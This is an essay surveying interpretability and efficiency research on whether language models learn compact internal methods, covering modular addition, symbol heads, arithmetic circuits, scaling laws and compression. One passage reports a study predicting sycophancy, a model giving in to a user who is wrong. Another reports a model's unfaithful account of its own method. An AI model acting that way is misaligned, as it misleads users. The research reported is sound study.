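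Remainders work like hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 run once around the circle. With *k* = 14, each number is 14 places further round than the one before. The network stores each position as the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).

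To add *a* and *b*, it combines their coordinates by the identities taught in school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

This gives the position of the sum. Nothing has to be done about sums above 112, since going past the end of the circle leads back to the start. Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* the score

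cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The score is exactly 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one place short of a full turn. The network therefore uses several frequencies and adds up the scores. In the example that Nanda, Chan and colleagues analysed in most detail, it used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while the answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 − 0.990 + 0.819 + 0.986 − 0.418, or about 1.4. The network can therefore use five frequencies and one rule instead of storing 12,769 separate answers.

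The frequencies are a novel basis in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, and they do well on all three tests. The waves appear in the network's activations. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others instead improved it slightly. The second result is evidence of screening off, because the details outside the compact description contributed nothing useful to the answers.

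The mechanism also formed gradually. Its components were already growing while the network still scored poorly on unseen sums, and the score rose sharply only afterwards. The network showed both a benchmark jump and an emergent capability, but anyone relying on the score alone would have dated the new organisation too late.

The obvious limitation is that the problem is small. The network was trained on only one operation, with numbers below 113, so its training never required using the circles for anything else.

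### Words as variables

Many language models can continue a pattern such as "lamp river lamp, stone bell stone, cup moss …" after a few examples. The answer is "cup" because the third word repeats the first, and knowing about cups and moss doesn't help to find it. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the network that do this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Berti and colleagues summarise the result as three stages, each relying on its own set of attention heads.

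In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace each word with its role in the pattern. "Lamp", "stone" and "cup" all become A, and "river", "bell" and "moss" become B. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the sequence of roles, predicting A after A B A, A B A, A B. In the later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that A currently stands for and produce "cup".

A linear decoder trained to tell A from B on one set of tokens was right more than 98% of the time on a completely different set. This is strong evidence of tracking. It is also some evidence of screening off, because at this stage the representation of the role hardly depends on which word fills it. Predicting the next role would require knowing the sequence of As and Bs, but not the words themselves.

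Yang and colleagues also intervened using causal mediation analysis, which transplants activations from one prompt into another to see whether the answer changes accordingly, and ablation, which disables chosen heads. But high decoding accuracy at one stage does not show that the three-stage description predicts the model's final answers as well as the full network would. Berti and colleagues conclude that such models develop "genuine, structured symbolic computations". The evidence supports this for the heads studied, though other parts of the network may also contribute to the answer.

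The finding is broader than those from the work on Othello and modular addition. The same arrangement appeared in three tasks: continuing rules such as A B A, analogies between strings of letters, and analogies between words. It also appeared in three model families (Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1), in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The much smaller GPT-2 models lacked robust symbol abstraction heads and did badly on the first task.

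### Arithmetic in larger models

The evidence from inside language models is mixed on whether they learn column addition, although many web pages explain it. Berti and colleagues describe research by Chen and colleagues (2024), which found that models adding multi-digit numbers build up hidden intermediate results digit by digit, with a marked change around the tenth layer. This process resembles the school method and improves accuracy, but it works less well on longer sequences, possibly because information is lost along the way.

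In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced simple sums in models including Llama 3 to a fairly small share of the neurons. Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the numbers, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit, and raises the probability of the answers that fit. No single neuron determines the answer. For 47 + 35, one neuron might favour everything from 75 to 90 and another everything that ends in 2. Only 82 fits both, so it gets the most support. When the researchers disabled the neurons for one pattern, the model did worse on the sums that the pattern applied to.

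The heuristics therefore pass the intervention test, and each one is easy to describe. But a correct account of the calculation has to add up the influence of many overlapping heuristics, which makes it long. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor a memorized table.

Anthropic researchers reached a partly similar view of their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They replaced parts of the network with more readable features, which tend to represent one thing each, and traced how the features influence one another to produce an answer. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct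 answer.

This method is compact even though it involves no carry. The last-digit pathway needs only the 100 combinations of two digits, or 55 if it ignores their order. The other pathway needs only a rough estimate, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart and any estimate within 5 of the true sum picks out the right one. The method gets harder to apply as numbers grow, because an estimate within 5 of a sum in the millions has to be right to about six digits, and most of the computation then goes into the estimate. Column addition doesn't have this problem, because each column is equally easy to add.

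The two studies may be describing the same calculation at different levels of detail. Many neurons that each favour some range of results would together act as a rough estimate, and neurons for last digits would act as the other pathway. If so, "two pathways" is a coarser description of the "bag of heuristics", and the important test is whether it predicts the model's mistakes as well as the finer description does. This would test screening off, and it is feasible because the two-pathway account predicts that a poor estimate should produce answers that are wrong by exactly 10.

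When the Anthropic researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. It presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from how it learned to calculate. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of a compact mechanism.

Krakauer and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from the Anthropic study. They quote its remark that faithfully describing the model's mechanisms apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", and compare the model's workings to a Rube Goldberg machine, which does something simple in a needlessly complicated way. The remark counts against a compact mechanism only if the graph already uses the best available variables. A graph of every molecule in a pipe would also be overwhelmingly large, even if the flow had a simple description. The Anthropic researchers had already done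 some coarse-graining by replacing raw neurons with more meaningful features, but the graph was still very large. A better choice of variables might still shorten the description, as "mine" and "yours" did for Othello.

### Orbits without Newton

Newton's law of gravity is the standard example of one idea that serves many purposes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict the motion of planets had also learned the law. They trained a transformer on many simulated solar systems that followed the law exactly, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would be next.

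They then trained the network further on a closely related task, predicting the force acting on each planet. A physicist who knew the inverse square law could calculate this force from the masses and the distance. The network predicted the forces poorly, and an automatic search for a formula that fitted its predictions found one that did not resemble the inverse square law. The search even found different formulas for different samples of solar systems.

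Circular orbits show how good predictions are possible without the law. A planet that goes round a circle of radius *r* in a time *T* will continue around the same circle at the same speed. A network that has seen part of the orbit can extend it from *r* and *T* alone. The planet's acceleration is

*a* = 4π²*r*/*T*²,

but the network has no need to calculate it. To arrive at Newton's law, one also has to compare planets. Kepler discovered in the seventeenth century that for all planets of the same star, *T*² is proportional to *r*³. Substituting this into the formula makes the acceleration proportional to 1/*r*². A network that treats each orbit as a separate curve can do without this step, although the step is what connects planets to falling objects and, by analogy, to electric charges.

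Krakauer and colleagues call next-token prediction a fragile measure of whether a network has an accurate model of the world. Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained on Othello. When they adapted the networks to output the board, the boards often contained wrong discs but still allowed the correct legal moves. The networks seem to have carried over the distinction between legal and illegal moves, which their training had rewarded, more readily than the position itself.

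This appears to conflict with the results from probes that recover the board state almost perfectly. But Nanda and colleagues' probes needed about 100,000 training samples to converge, and a probe trained on that many can pick up any information that is present in a suitable form. Adapting a network to a new task from limited examples shows what it uses by default. This default matters more for Krakauer and colleagues' idea of intelligence, because a compact model does not give the network "more with less" if the network cannot easily put it to another use.

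The orbit experiment examined a network's behaviour after further training and did not trace its internal mechanism, so the network might have contained the law in some form that the further training failed to use. The network was also trained only on orbits. Physicists came to trust the inverse square law partly because it also explained falling objects and tides, and orbits alone give weaker grounds for favouring the law over a collection of curves.

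### Variables that predict themselves

The studies above start from a task and look for the variables it ought to involve. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, instead use an automatic procedure to search for summary variables, without deciding in advance what the variables should represent. They require the variables' current values to predict their future values. Of the studies here, theirs applies the screening-off test most literally.

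Let *x* be the activations in a middle layer for all the text so far, and *z* a summary of them. The summary screens off the activations if

*I*(*z*ₜ₊₁; *z*ₜ, *x*ₜ) ≈ *I*(*z*ₜ₊₁; *z*ₜ),

where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, someone who already knows the present summary learns almost nothing more about the next one from the activations. The letters a and b in the four-state process met this condition exactly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu run their language models without randomness, so the activations completely determine what comes next, and the question becomes how well one can predict *z*ₜ₊₁ from *z*ₜ alone.

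Their procedure trains two small networks while the language model stays fixed. An encoder compresses the activations, which contain hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, into a summary of 128 numbers for the whole text so far. A predictor forecasts the next summary from the current one. Training adjusts both networks to make the forecasts accurate.

The researchers measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always guessing the average. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the much smaller Pythia-160M on mathematical solutions and on children's stories. The new summaries scored 0.908, 0.924, 0.979 and 0.925 in the four combinations. The alternatives included the raw activations and a standard statistical compression to 128 numbers, and the best of them scored 0.716, 0.574, 0.786 and 0.705. Making the predictor larger did not close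 the gap.

These figures are weaker evidence than they may appear, because each representation had to predict only itself. After 1,000 tokens, for example, the next token can shift a running average of all the activations so far by only about a thousandth of the difference between its activation and the average. The average therefore predicts its own future almost perfectly, and would do so even in a network with no interesting organisation. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their summary with one alternative designed to change slowly, which scored no better than the statistical compression, but they did not include a long running average. A high *R*² therefore has to be combined with evidence that the summary is informative about what the model does.

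There is some evidence of this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu sorted the summaries of GPT-OSS-20B into 64 clusters, then merged these into 12 groups, using a procedure that was given no information about mathematics. The groups corresponded to recognisable phases of a solution, such as restating the problem, manipulating symbols and checking candidate answers. In one example, the sequence repeatedly left the symbol manipulation phase when the model wrote text questioning an earlier step. However, another language model named the groups, and the researchers regard the labels as summaries rather than definitive explanations.

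They also nudged the activations to move the summary towards a chosen cluster. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, the model normally added them one at a time, but a push towards a cluster associated with recalling formulas made it use *n*(*n* + 1)/2. In a more systematic trial with 33 prompts, a push towards a cluster associated with resolving ambiguity had the expected effect in 30, compared with 20 for the same attempt using sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into separate features.

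Steering worked only between methods that the model was already likely to use. For the sum from 1 to 61, the model kept using the formula no matter how the researchers pushed it to add the numbers one by one. The summary therefore selects among existing methods without creating new ones.

Screening off fails most clearly in a test on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to predict from the first 5 to 10% of a reply whether the model would give in. The general-purpose summary did better than chance, but a second version, which they had trained with examples of sycophantic and steadfast replies, did clearly better. They used the same simple classifier to read both versions, and each had only 128 numbers. The activations evidently contained information about the coming reply that the general-purpose summary had either lost or stored in a less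 accessible form, so knowing the finer details did help in practice to predict this behaviour.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compare the second version to a physicist's choice between the variables of fluid flow and those of elasticity. The comparison is reasonable, since no single coarse-graining of a material answers every question. But it means they have found a way to construct useful effective theories for particular purposes, not one compact theory that governs the whole model. They say themselves that the results are not a complete or universal theory of how language models compute.

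### One mechanism, many tasks

The small network trained on modular addition offers the strongest evidence of an emergent capability, because its five frequencies pass all three tests. The Othello network's representation of the board passes two and part of the third. Each network learned only one task, so neither can show whether one compact internal model serves many purposes.

There is some evidence of reuse in larger models. The symbol abstraction heads are the strongest example, because a role such as A can stand for any word and the same arrangement appears in three kinds of problem. However, all three involve spotting which elements repeat or correspond, and it is unclear from Berti and colleagues' account how far the three rely on the same heads.

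The Anthropic researchers found reuse on a smaller scale. The features that add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active in text with no explicit sum, such as a citation whose publication year can be calculated from the journal's starting year and volume number. The model therefore used the same piece of arithmetic in tasks that look quite different, even though its overall method of addition is a patchwork.

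Language models may also share machinery across languages. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025), which Berti and colleagues also review, examined 20 openly available models in six languages. Fewer than 1% of the neurons were specifically connected with language. Some of these were active in all six languages and others in only one, and switching off the shared ones did disproportionately more damage. This result passes the intervention test, but a list of important neurons is not yet an effective theory, because it doesn't specify which variables the neurons represent or what rules those variables follow.

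Emergent intelligence also requires that a system can easily modify its compact models, and this is the requirement with the least evidence. None of these experiments gave a language model a new ability through a change to its mechanism as small as the new carrying limit for clock times. The orbit study came closest to testing for such a change, but its network predicted motion accurately without being able to turn those predictions into a usable law of force.

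## Does a larger model do more with less, or only more?

Krakauer and colleagues associate intelligence with doing "more with less", but for a language model "less" can refer to any of five quantities: its parameters, its training data, the computation used in training, the computation used for each answer, and the length of the shortest description of its method. Reducing one often increases another. The column method stores far less than the lookup table for three-digit sums, but it takes three steps to reach an answer that the table gives in one. The small network that learned modular addition ended up with a very compact method, but only after training for much longer than it needed to memorize its examples.

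Language models show the same trade-offs. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, compared 56 models whose weights anyone can download. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, has only half a billion parameters and is cheap to run, but Alibaba trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, or 36,000 for each parameter. Others are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative groups of neurons and use only a few of them for each token. Three models from Alibaba's earlier Qwen1.5 series show the effect:

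| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | Operations per token | Loss in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small | 4 billion | 4 billion | 7.3 billion | 3.175 |
| Ordinary, large | 14 billion | 14 billion | 27.2 billion | 2.944 |
| Mixture of experts | 14.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 4.9 billion | 2.895 |

The mixture-of-experts model predicts text slightly better than the large ordinary one with less than a fifth of the computation, but it takes up just as much storage.

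### Counting the weights

Description length is the measure closest to Krakauer and colleagues' idea of a few compact principles. It is the number of bits needed to specify a model of some data, plus the number needed to specify whatever the model fails to predict. The best model minimizes this total.

Listing the answers to all one million three-digit sums takes 11 million bits, because each answer is a number from 0 to 1,998 and takes 11 bits. The column method predicts every answer correctly and needs only 200 facts of 5 bits each (4 for the digit and 1 for the carry), or 1,000 bits, plus a short program to apply them. A rule that was right only nine times out of ten would be far less useful, because marking and correcting its mistakes would take about 1.6 million bits.

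A language model's loss is a description length. Dividing it by the natural logarithm of 2 gives the average number of bits per token that a good coding scheme needs, because such schemes give short codes to tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues applied this connection in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They converted images and audio into characters that a language model could process, and the model compressed them better than PNG and FLAC, the standard lossless formats. The largest model they used, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, also compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia text to about 8% of its size.

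These figures count only the compressed data and leave out the model needed to decompress it. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the complete description of that gigabyte of text, including the model, is about 140 times longer than the text.

The verdict changes again with more text. Yuan and colleagues measured a loss of 3.590 bits per token for the 0.6-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series and 2.751 bits for the 14-billion one, on text that takes 33.8 bits per token uncompressed. If those losses held for any amount of text, and each parameter took 16 bits, the complete descriptions would have these sizes in gigabytes:

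| Amount of text | Uncompressed | With the 0.6-billion model | With the 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 4.2 | 1.6 | 28.3 |
| 256 billion tokens | 1,082 | 116 | 116 |
| 18 trillion tokens | 76,050 | 8,079 | 6,218 |

Up to about 256 billion tokens, the small model gives the shorter description. Beyond that, the large model does, because its better predictions save more space than its extra weights add. Developers now train on trillions of tokens, so a larger model can be the shorter description of its own training text, even counting every parameter.

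That saving is real, but it need not come from general ideas. Suppose storing a fact takes 100 bits of weights and saves one bit each time the fact comes up. Storing it breaks even after 100 mentions, and a model could shorten its description by accumulating millions of facts that come up more often than that. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* points out that the training text runs to tens of terabytes and the resulting model only to gigabytes. The model can't hold all of the text, but it has plenty of room for what the text repeats.

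The size of the weights is also only an upper limit on the length of their shortest description. A table of a million sums takes 11 million bits, but a very short program could fill it in. A sender and a receiver can get round this problem by not sending the weights. They start with identical untrained networks and train them on each token as soon as the receiver has decoded it. The length of the message is then the sum of the losses during training plus the length of the training program. A network that needs fewer tokens to learn produces a shorter message, so this version of description length is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by economy.

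### Information capacity

Yuan and colleagues wanted a single score for how efficiently a model predicts text. Their measure, information capacity, is

(*s* − *ℓ* + *b*) / log₂ *F*,

where *s* is the average uncompressed size of a token in bits, *ℓ* is the loss in bits per token, *F* is the number of operations per token, and *b* is a fixed offset. For the 14-billion Qwen3 model, with *b* = −24, the score is (33.8 − 2.751 − 24)/34.7 = 0.203. The 0.6-billion model gets 0.207.

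These scores are so close because Yuan and colleagues chose the offset to make them close. Without it, scores fell steadily as models grew, which made it awkward to compare one series with another. They found that the offset did not change the ranking of the series, but it completely determines the ranking of sizes within a series:

| Offset | 0.6-billion model | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.007 | 0.894 |
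| −24 (published) | 0.207 | 0.203 |
| −28 | 0.074 | 0.088 |

The measure therefore cannot show whether larger models are more economical, but the measurements behind it are more helpful. Between the two smallest Qwen3 models, each doubling of computation per token lowered the loss by about 0.20 bits. Between the two largest, the reduction was only 0.13 bits. The larger models were better predictors, but each further improvement took more computation than the last. This pattern is regular enough that Yuan and colleagues used it to estimate the loss of a 72-billion-parameter model from that of a 0.5-billion-parameter one, with an error of 0.5%.

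Comparisons between series have a different problem, which is that the score depends mostly on the tokenizer, the fixed list of words and word pieces that developers draw up before training. A list with longer pieces puts more text into each token, so the model needs fewer steps. This saves money but has little to do with what the network has learned. Across models, the average amount of text per token had a correlation above 0.98 with information capacity. Further training can also lower the score while improving the answers. The score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 0.176 to 0.160 after it was trained to follow instructions, because that training made it worse at predicting ordinary text.

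### Intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, does count the weights. Choi's intelligence density is

log₂ *N* / *C*,

where *C* is the system's total description length in bits and *N* is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other more briefly.

For addition, Choi's method counts every pair of numbers separately. There are 10⁶ pairs of three-digit numbers, so log₂ *N* is about 20. The lookup table takes 11 million bits and has a density of about 0.000002. The column method takes 1,000 bits and has a density of 0.02. With six-digit numbers, the table's density falls to about two parts in a trillion, while the column method's density doubles to 0.04. Choi says that a system knows a domain if its description stays the same length while its independent outputs increase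 without limit, and memorizes it if the description has to grow with the number of outputs.

An electronic circuit that adds numbers falls between these two cases. It needs about twice as many components to add numbers twice as long, so its density remains constant. Choi counts this as computing without knowing, even though the circuit and the column method give the same answer to every sum within the circuit's range.

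The definition also makes "more with more" precise. The logarithms of *N* add across unrelated domains, so a model with ten times the weights keeps the same density if it covers ten times as many domains of equal size. A larger model does more with less only if the number of domains grows faster than the number of weights.

Nobody has measured this for a language model. Choi argues that language models know many domains because they apply the same fixed weights at every token, however long the text gets. Fixed weights guarantee that the description doesn't grow, but not that the model's sums stay right as the numbers get longer. Choi deliberately leaves correctness out of the definition, so a model that produced an endless variety of wrong sums would have the same density as one that added perfectly.

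The definition of independence also uses the shortest possible description of an output, which no program can compute in general. Choi answers that it is often enough to know how fast *N* grows. That can separate a table from an algorithm, but it does not help compare two models of different sizes, which both have fixed weights and, on Choi's argument, both know their domains.

Choi does explain why an intelligent system might store much more than it seems to need. People memorize the multiplication table although they could work out 3 × 4 by repeated addition. Stored answers lower the density but save time. A model full of memorized results could therefore still contain a compact method and use it only when memory fails.

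The company PrismML uses "intelligence density" differently, to measure how much benchmark performance fits into a phone's memory. According to Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B*, the company calculates it from a model's error rate and its size in gigabytes. A model that is wrong a quarter of the time scores 2 (−log₂ 0.25), so at 4 gigabytes its density is 0.5.

### Learning from fewer tokens

Larger models do more with less most clearly in their use of training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens. In a recent example from Yuan and colleagues' figures, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a loss of 3.648 bits after 18 trillion tokens, while a Qwen2 model with three times as many parameters reached 3.272 bits after only 7 trillion.

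A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) shows what the saving costs. They estimated the loss, measured with natural logarithms, as

1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.22. With 10 billion parameters, the formula gives the same loss after about 74 billion tokens. The larger model needs thirteen times less text. It also needs about a quarter less training computation, which is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*. But it takes up ten times the storage and uses about ten times the computation for every token it writes. Later researchers revised the constants, and their version gives an even larger saving in data.

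Gu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, found something similar for individual facts. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text, and the model learned almost nothing about facts that came up too rarely. The frequency needed to learn a fact fell somewhat faster than model size increased. They explain that a small model uses its limited capacity for patterns that reduce the loss more, while a larger one has capacity left over for rare facts. On this explanation, the larger model learns from fewer examples because it has more capacity, without needing a better method.

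### Sharing between languages and tasks

A model would do more with less, in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, if it used the same internal parts for more purposes as it grew. The Anthropic researchers who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied how it handles the same question in different languages. The proportion of its features that it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model. A model that stores the idea of "opposite" once, and separately learns how each language expresses it, needs much less machinery than one that stores the idea again for every language.

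However, this comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than size. The same problem affects the study of 20 open models that found neurons active in all six of its languages. Berti and colleagues report that the share of these neurons rose from one generation of models to the next. Newer models also have better training data and more text in other languages, so the trend can't be attributed to scale alone.

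There is a mathematical reason to care about sharing. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, review a 2025 result by Zakerinia and colleagues on learning several tasks at once. With *n* tasks and *m* examples of each, the average error on new cases exceeds the average error on the training examples by at most

√[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / (2*mn*)],

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. *K* is the number of bits needed to describe the models for all the tasks together, and the number of parameters does not appear.

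Suppose ten tasks have 10,000 examples each. If every task needs its own 20,000-bit model, *K* is 200,000 and the limit is about 0.83, which guarantees very little. If the tasks share a 20,000-bit core and each adds only 1,000 bits, *K* is 30,000 and the limit drops to 0.32. Sharing shortens the description, which gives a better guarantee on new cases for the same amount of data. A network with billions of parameters can benefit too, if what it has learned has a short description. The theorem doesn't show whether this is true of any particular language model.

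Symbol abstraction heads, which let a model do more with less, may depend more on training data than on model size. The GPT-2 models have no robust ones, but the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, three-quarters as many as the smallest model in which Yang and colleagues found the heads. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and trained it on far less text than the newer models, which seems a likelier explanation than the difference of half a billion parameters. Berti and colleagues also leave open whether the threshold depends on size or training data. To separate the two, researchers would have to look for the heads in models of different sizes trained on the same text.

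### Recall and reasoning in the Pythia models

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) used the Pythia models to test whether larger models rely more or less on the statistics of their training text. These models range from about 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all of them learned from the Pile, a public collection of text that researchers can search.

Wang and colleagues matched phrases in a task's questions with related phrases in its answers, then counted how often both occurred in the same training document. For example, if 1,000 documents mention "the capital of Peru" and 800 of those also mention "Lima", the pair gets a value of 0.8. They ranked the pairs once by this value and once by the probability that the model gave to the answer phrase, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings are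 identical. They call this agreement distributional memorization, and treat its absence as generalization.

| Task | Agreement with the training text | Trend as models grow |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Strongest, above 0.35 | Rises |
| School and professional exams (MMLU), knowledge questions | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| The same exams, reasoning questions | Generally weaker | Falls |
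| Translation | Not statistically significant | Larger models write more phrase pairs absent from the training text |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not statistically significant | Rankings disagree more |

Berti and colleagues' survey groups MMLU's knowledge questions with trivia, but Wang and colleagues found opposite trends for the two. They suggest that the MMLU questions cover rarer facts, which a model can get right only by departing from the raw frequencies in its training data.

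The trivia result fits "more with more" well. Separately, Gan and colleagues report that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters. Translation is the best evidence here for doing more with less. The larger models translated better while relying less on phrase pairs from the Pile, and Wang and colleagues think the models were transferring skills between languages.

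The mathematics result is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. All the Pythia models scored below 5% on GSM8K, so there was hardly any successful reasoning to explain. Because Wang and colleagues define generalization as disagreement with the training statistics, a model that guessed at random would appear to generalize very well. They also rewrote each task's instructions to resemble the training text more or less closely. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, familiar wording raised the trivia score from 23.2% to 28.7%, but unfamiliar wording raised the mathematics score only from 2.7% to 2.8%.

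### Shrinking a large model

If a large model has learned something more general than a small one, it might keep the advantage after engineers reduce it to the same size. They can prune it by removing parameters, quantize it by storing each parameter with fewer bits, or use low-rank decomposition to replace a large grid of weights with the product of smaller ones. Berti and colleagues describe tests of about 40 such methods by Ma and colleagues (2026). Performance declined slowly up to a threshold and then collapsed. The collapse came after 55 to 65% of the weights were removed individually, or when quantization went below 3 bits per weight.

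Ma and colleagues combined compression methods to shrink models to about a tenth of their size with almost no loss. A compressed LLaMA-2-7B scored 55.0 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while LLaMA-3.2-1B, which takes up a similar amount of memory, scored 45.0. They concluded that the large model had learned general features that a small one never learns.

The choice of comparison model undermines this conclusion. Berti and colleagues call LLaMA-3.2-1B "natively trained", but Meta said at its release that it had made the model by pruning an 8-billion-parameter one and training the result partly on the outputs of larger models. The test therefore compared two ways of shrinking a large model.

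*CoCurve* (2026) includes a fairer comparison. Its researchers pruned a fifth of Mistral-Small-24B, quantized the rest, and compared it with Mistral-7B on twelve tasks:

| Model | Peak memory in gigabytes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, original | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, pruned and quantized | 12.1 | 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 14.2 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B, quantized | 4.5 | 61.7 |

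The shrunken large model beats the original small one with slightly less memory. But quantizing barely lowers the small model's score. The quantized small model scores less than two points below the shrunken large one and needs little more than a third of its memory. The two Mistral models also come from different training runs, so size may not account for the whole difference.

The result also depends on which training is counted. *Small LLMs* (2026) found that a pruned model did better than a small one trained from scratch when both got the same amount of training, counting only the pruned model's training after pruning. When the researchers also counted the tokens used to train the large parent, a longer run from scratch overtook models that had lost whole blocks of their structure, but not models that had lost scattered individual weights. This is some of the better evidence that training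 a large network leads to solutions that training a small one does not, although many of the large network's weights are unnecessary afterwards.

Larger models also tolerate compression better. *UniComp* (2026) reports that pruned models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters kept as little as 6 to 25% of their performance on GSM8K, while larger models generally kept more. Ma and colleagues attribute this to "redundancy buffers" that grow with size. But redundancy is uneconomical, because a model that works almost as well with half its weights was using twice as many as it needed to store its method.

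How far compression can go is unclear. *Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) gives a proof and experiments showing that low-rank decomposition and quantization interfere with each other, contrary to Ma and colleagues' claim that different compression methods do not. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) tested whether a method from the physics of many interacting particles would give short, efficient descriptions of the weights, and found that it did not for models of up to 7 or 8 billion parameters. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than 10 billion bits, compared with 1,000 for the column method, though the model does far more than add.

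### The price in data and money

The strongest evidence against the idea that models do more with less is the amount of text they need. Children learn their first language from fewer than 100 million words, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023). Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which is about 13.5 trillion words, or more than 100,000 times as much.

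The comparison with children is somewhat unfair to the models, because children also see and touch the things people talk about, and they inherit brains shaped by evolution. Models also learn dozens of languages, several programming languages and the contents of an encyclopedia, which no child does. The BabyLM competition made the comparison more even by limiting entrants to at most 100 million words of training text. On the organisers' tests, which concentrated on language, the best entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words, so a neural network can learn much of grammar from far less text. However, the winners went over their text hundreds of times, making up for the smaller amount of data with extra computation.

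At the other extreme, adding training text now lowers loss very little. Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 have the same design and differ mainly in the amount of training text, which Alibaba increased from 7 trillion tokens to 18 trillion. On Yuan and colleagues' mixed collection of text, the loss of the 72-billion-parameter model fell from 2.518 to 2.507 bits. A small change in average loss can hide large gains on particular tasks, but using 11 trillion more tokens to lower the loss by about a hundredth of a bit is hardly doing more with less.

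Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive training runs had also grown, by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Frontier developers were spending more to get more capable models, whether or not the models themselves were becoming more efficient.

### Cheaper models every year

The computation and money needed to reach a given level of performance have fallen quickly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it attributed a factor of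 about 3 a year to better algorithms.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) define a model's density as the number of parameters a model from a reference series would need to match its benchmark scores, divided by the number of parameters the model actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubled roughly every three and a half months, a trend they call the "densing law". Yuan and colleagues object that the reference series may differ from the tested model in design and training data, which could bias the result, especially for mixture-of-experts models.

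All these trends compare different models made at different times, so they measure the field's efficiency. Engineers have learned to select better text, train small models on the answers of large ones, and activate only part of a network at once. Some of these changes may also help networks learn more general methods, but a falling price doesn't show which ones do. If storage became a thousand times cheaper, so would a lookup table for six-digit sums, but the table still wouldn't contain any seven-digit sums.

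## Can models learn an unfamiliar task from little experience?

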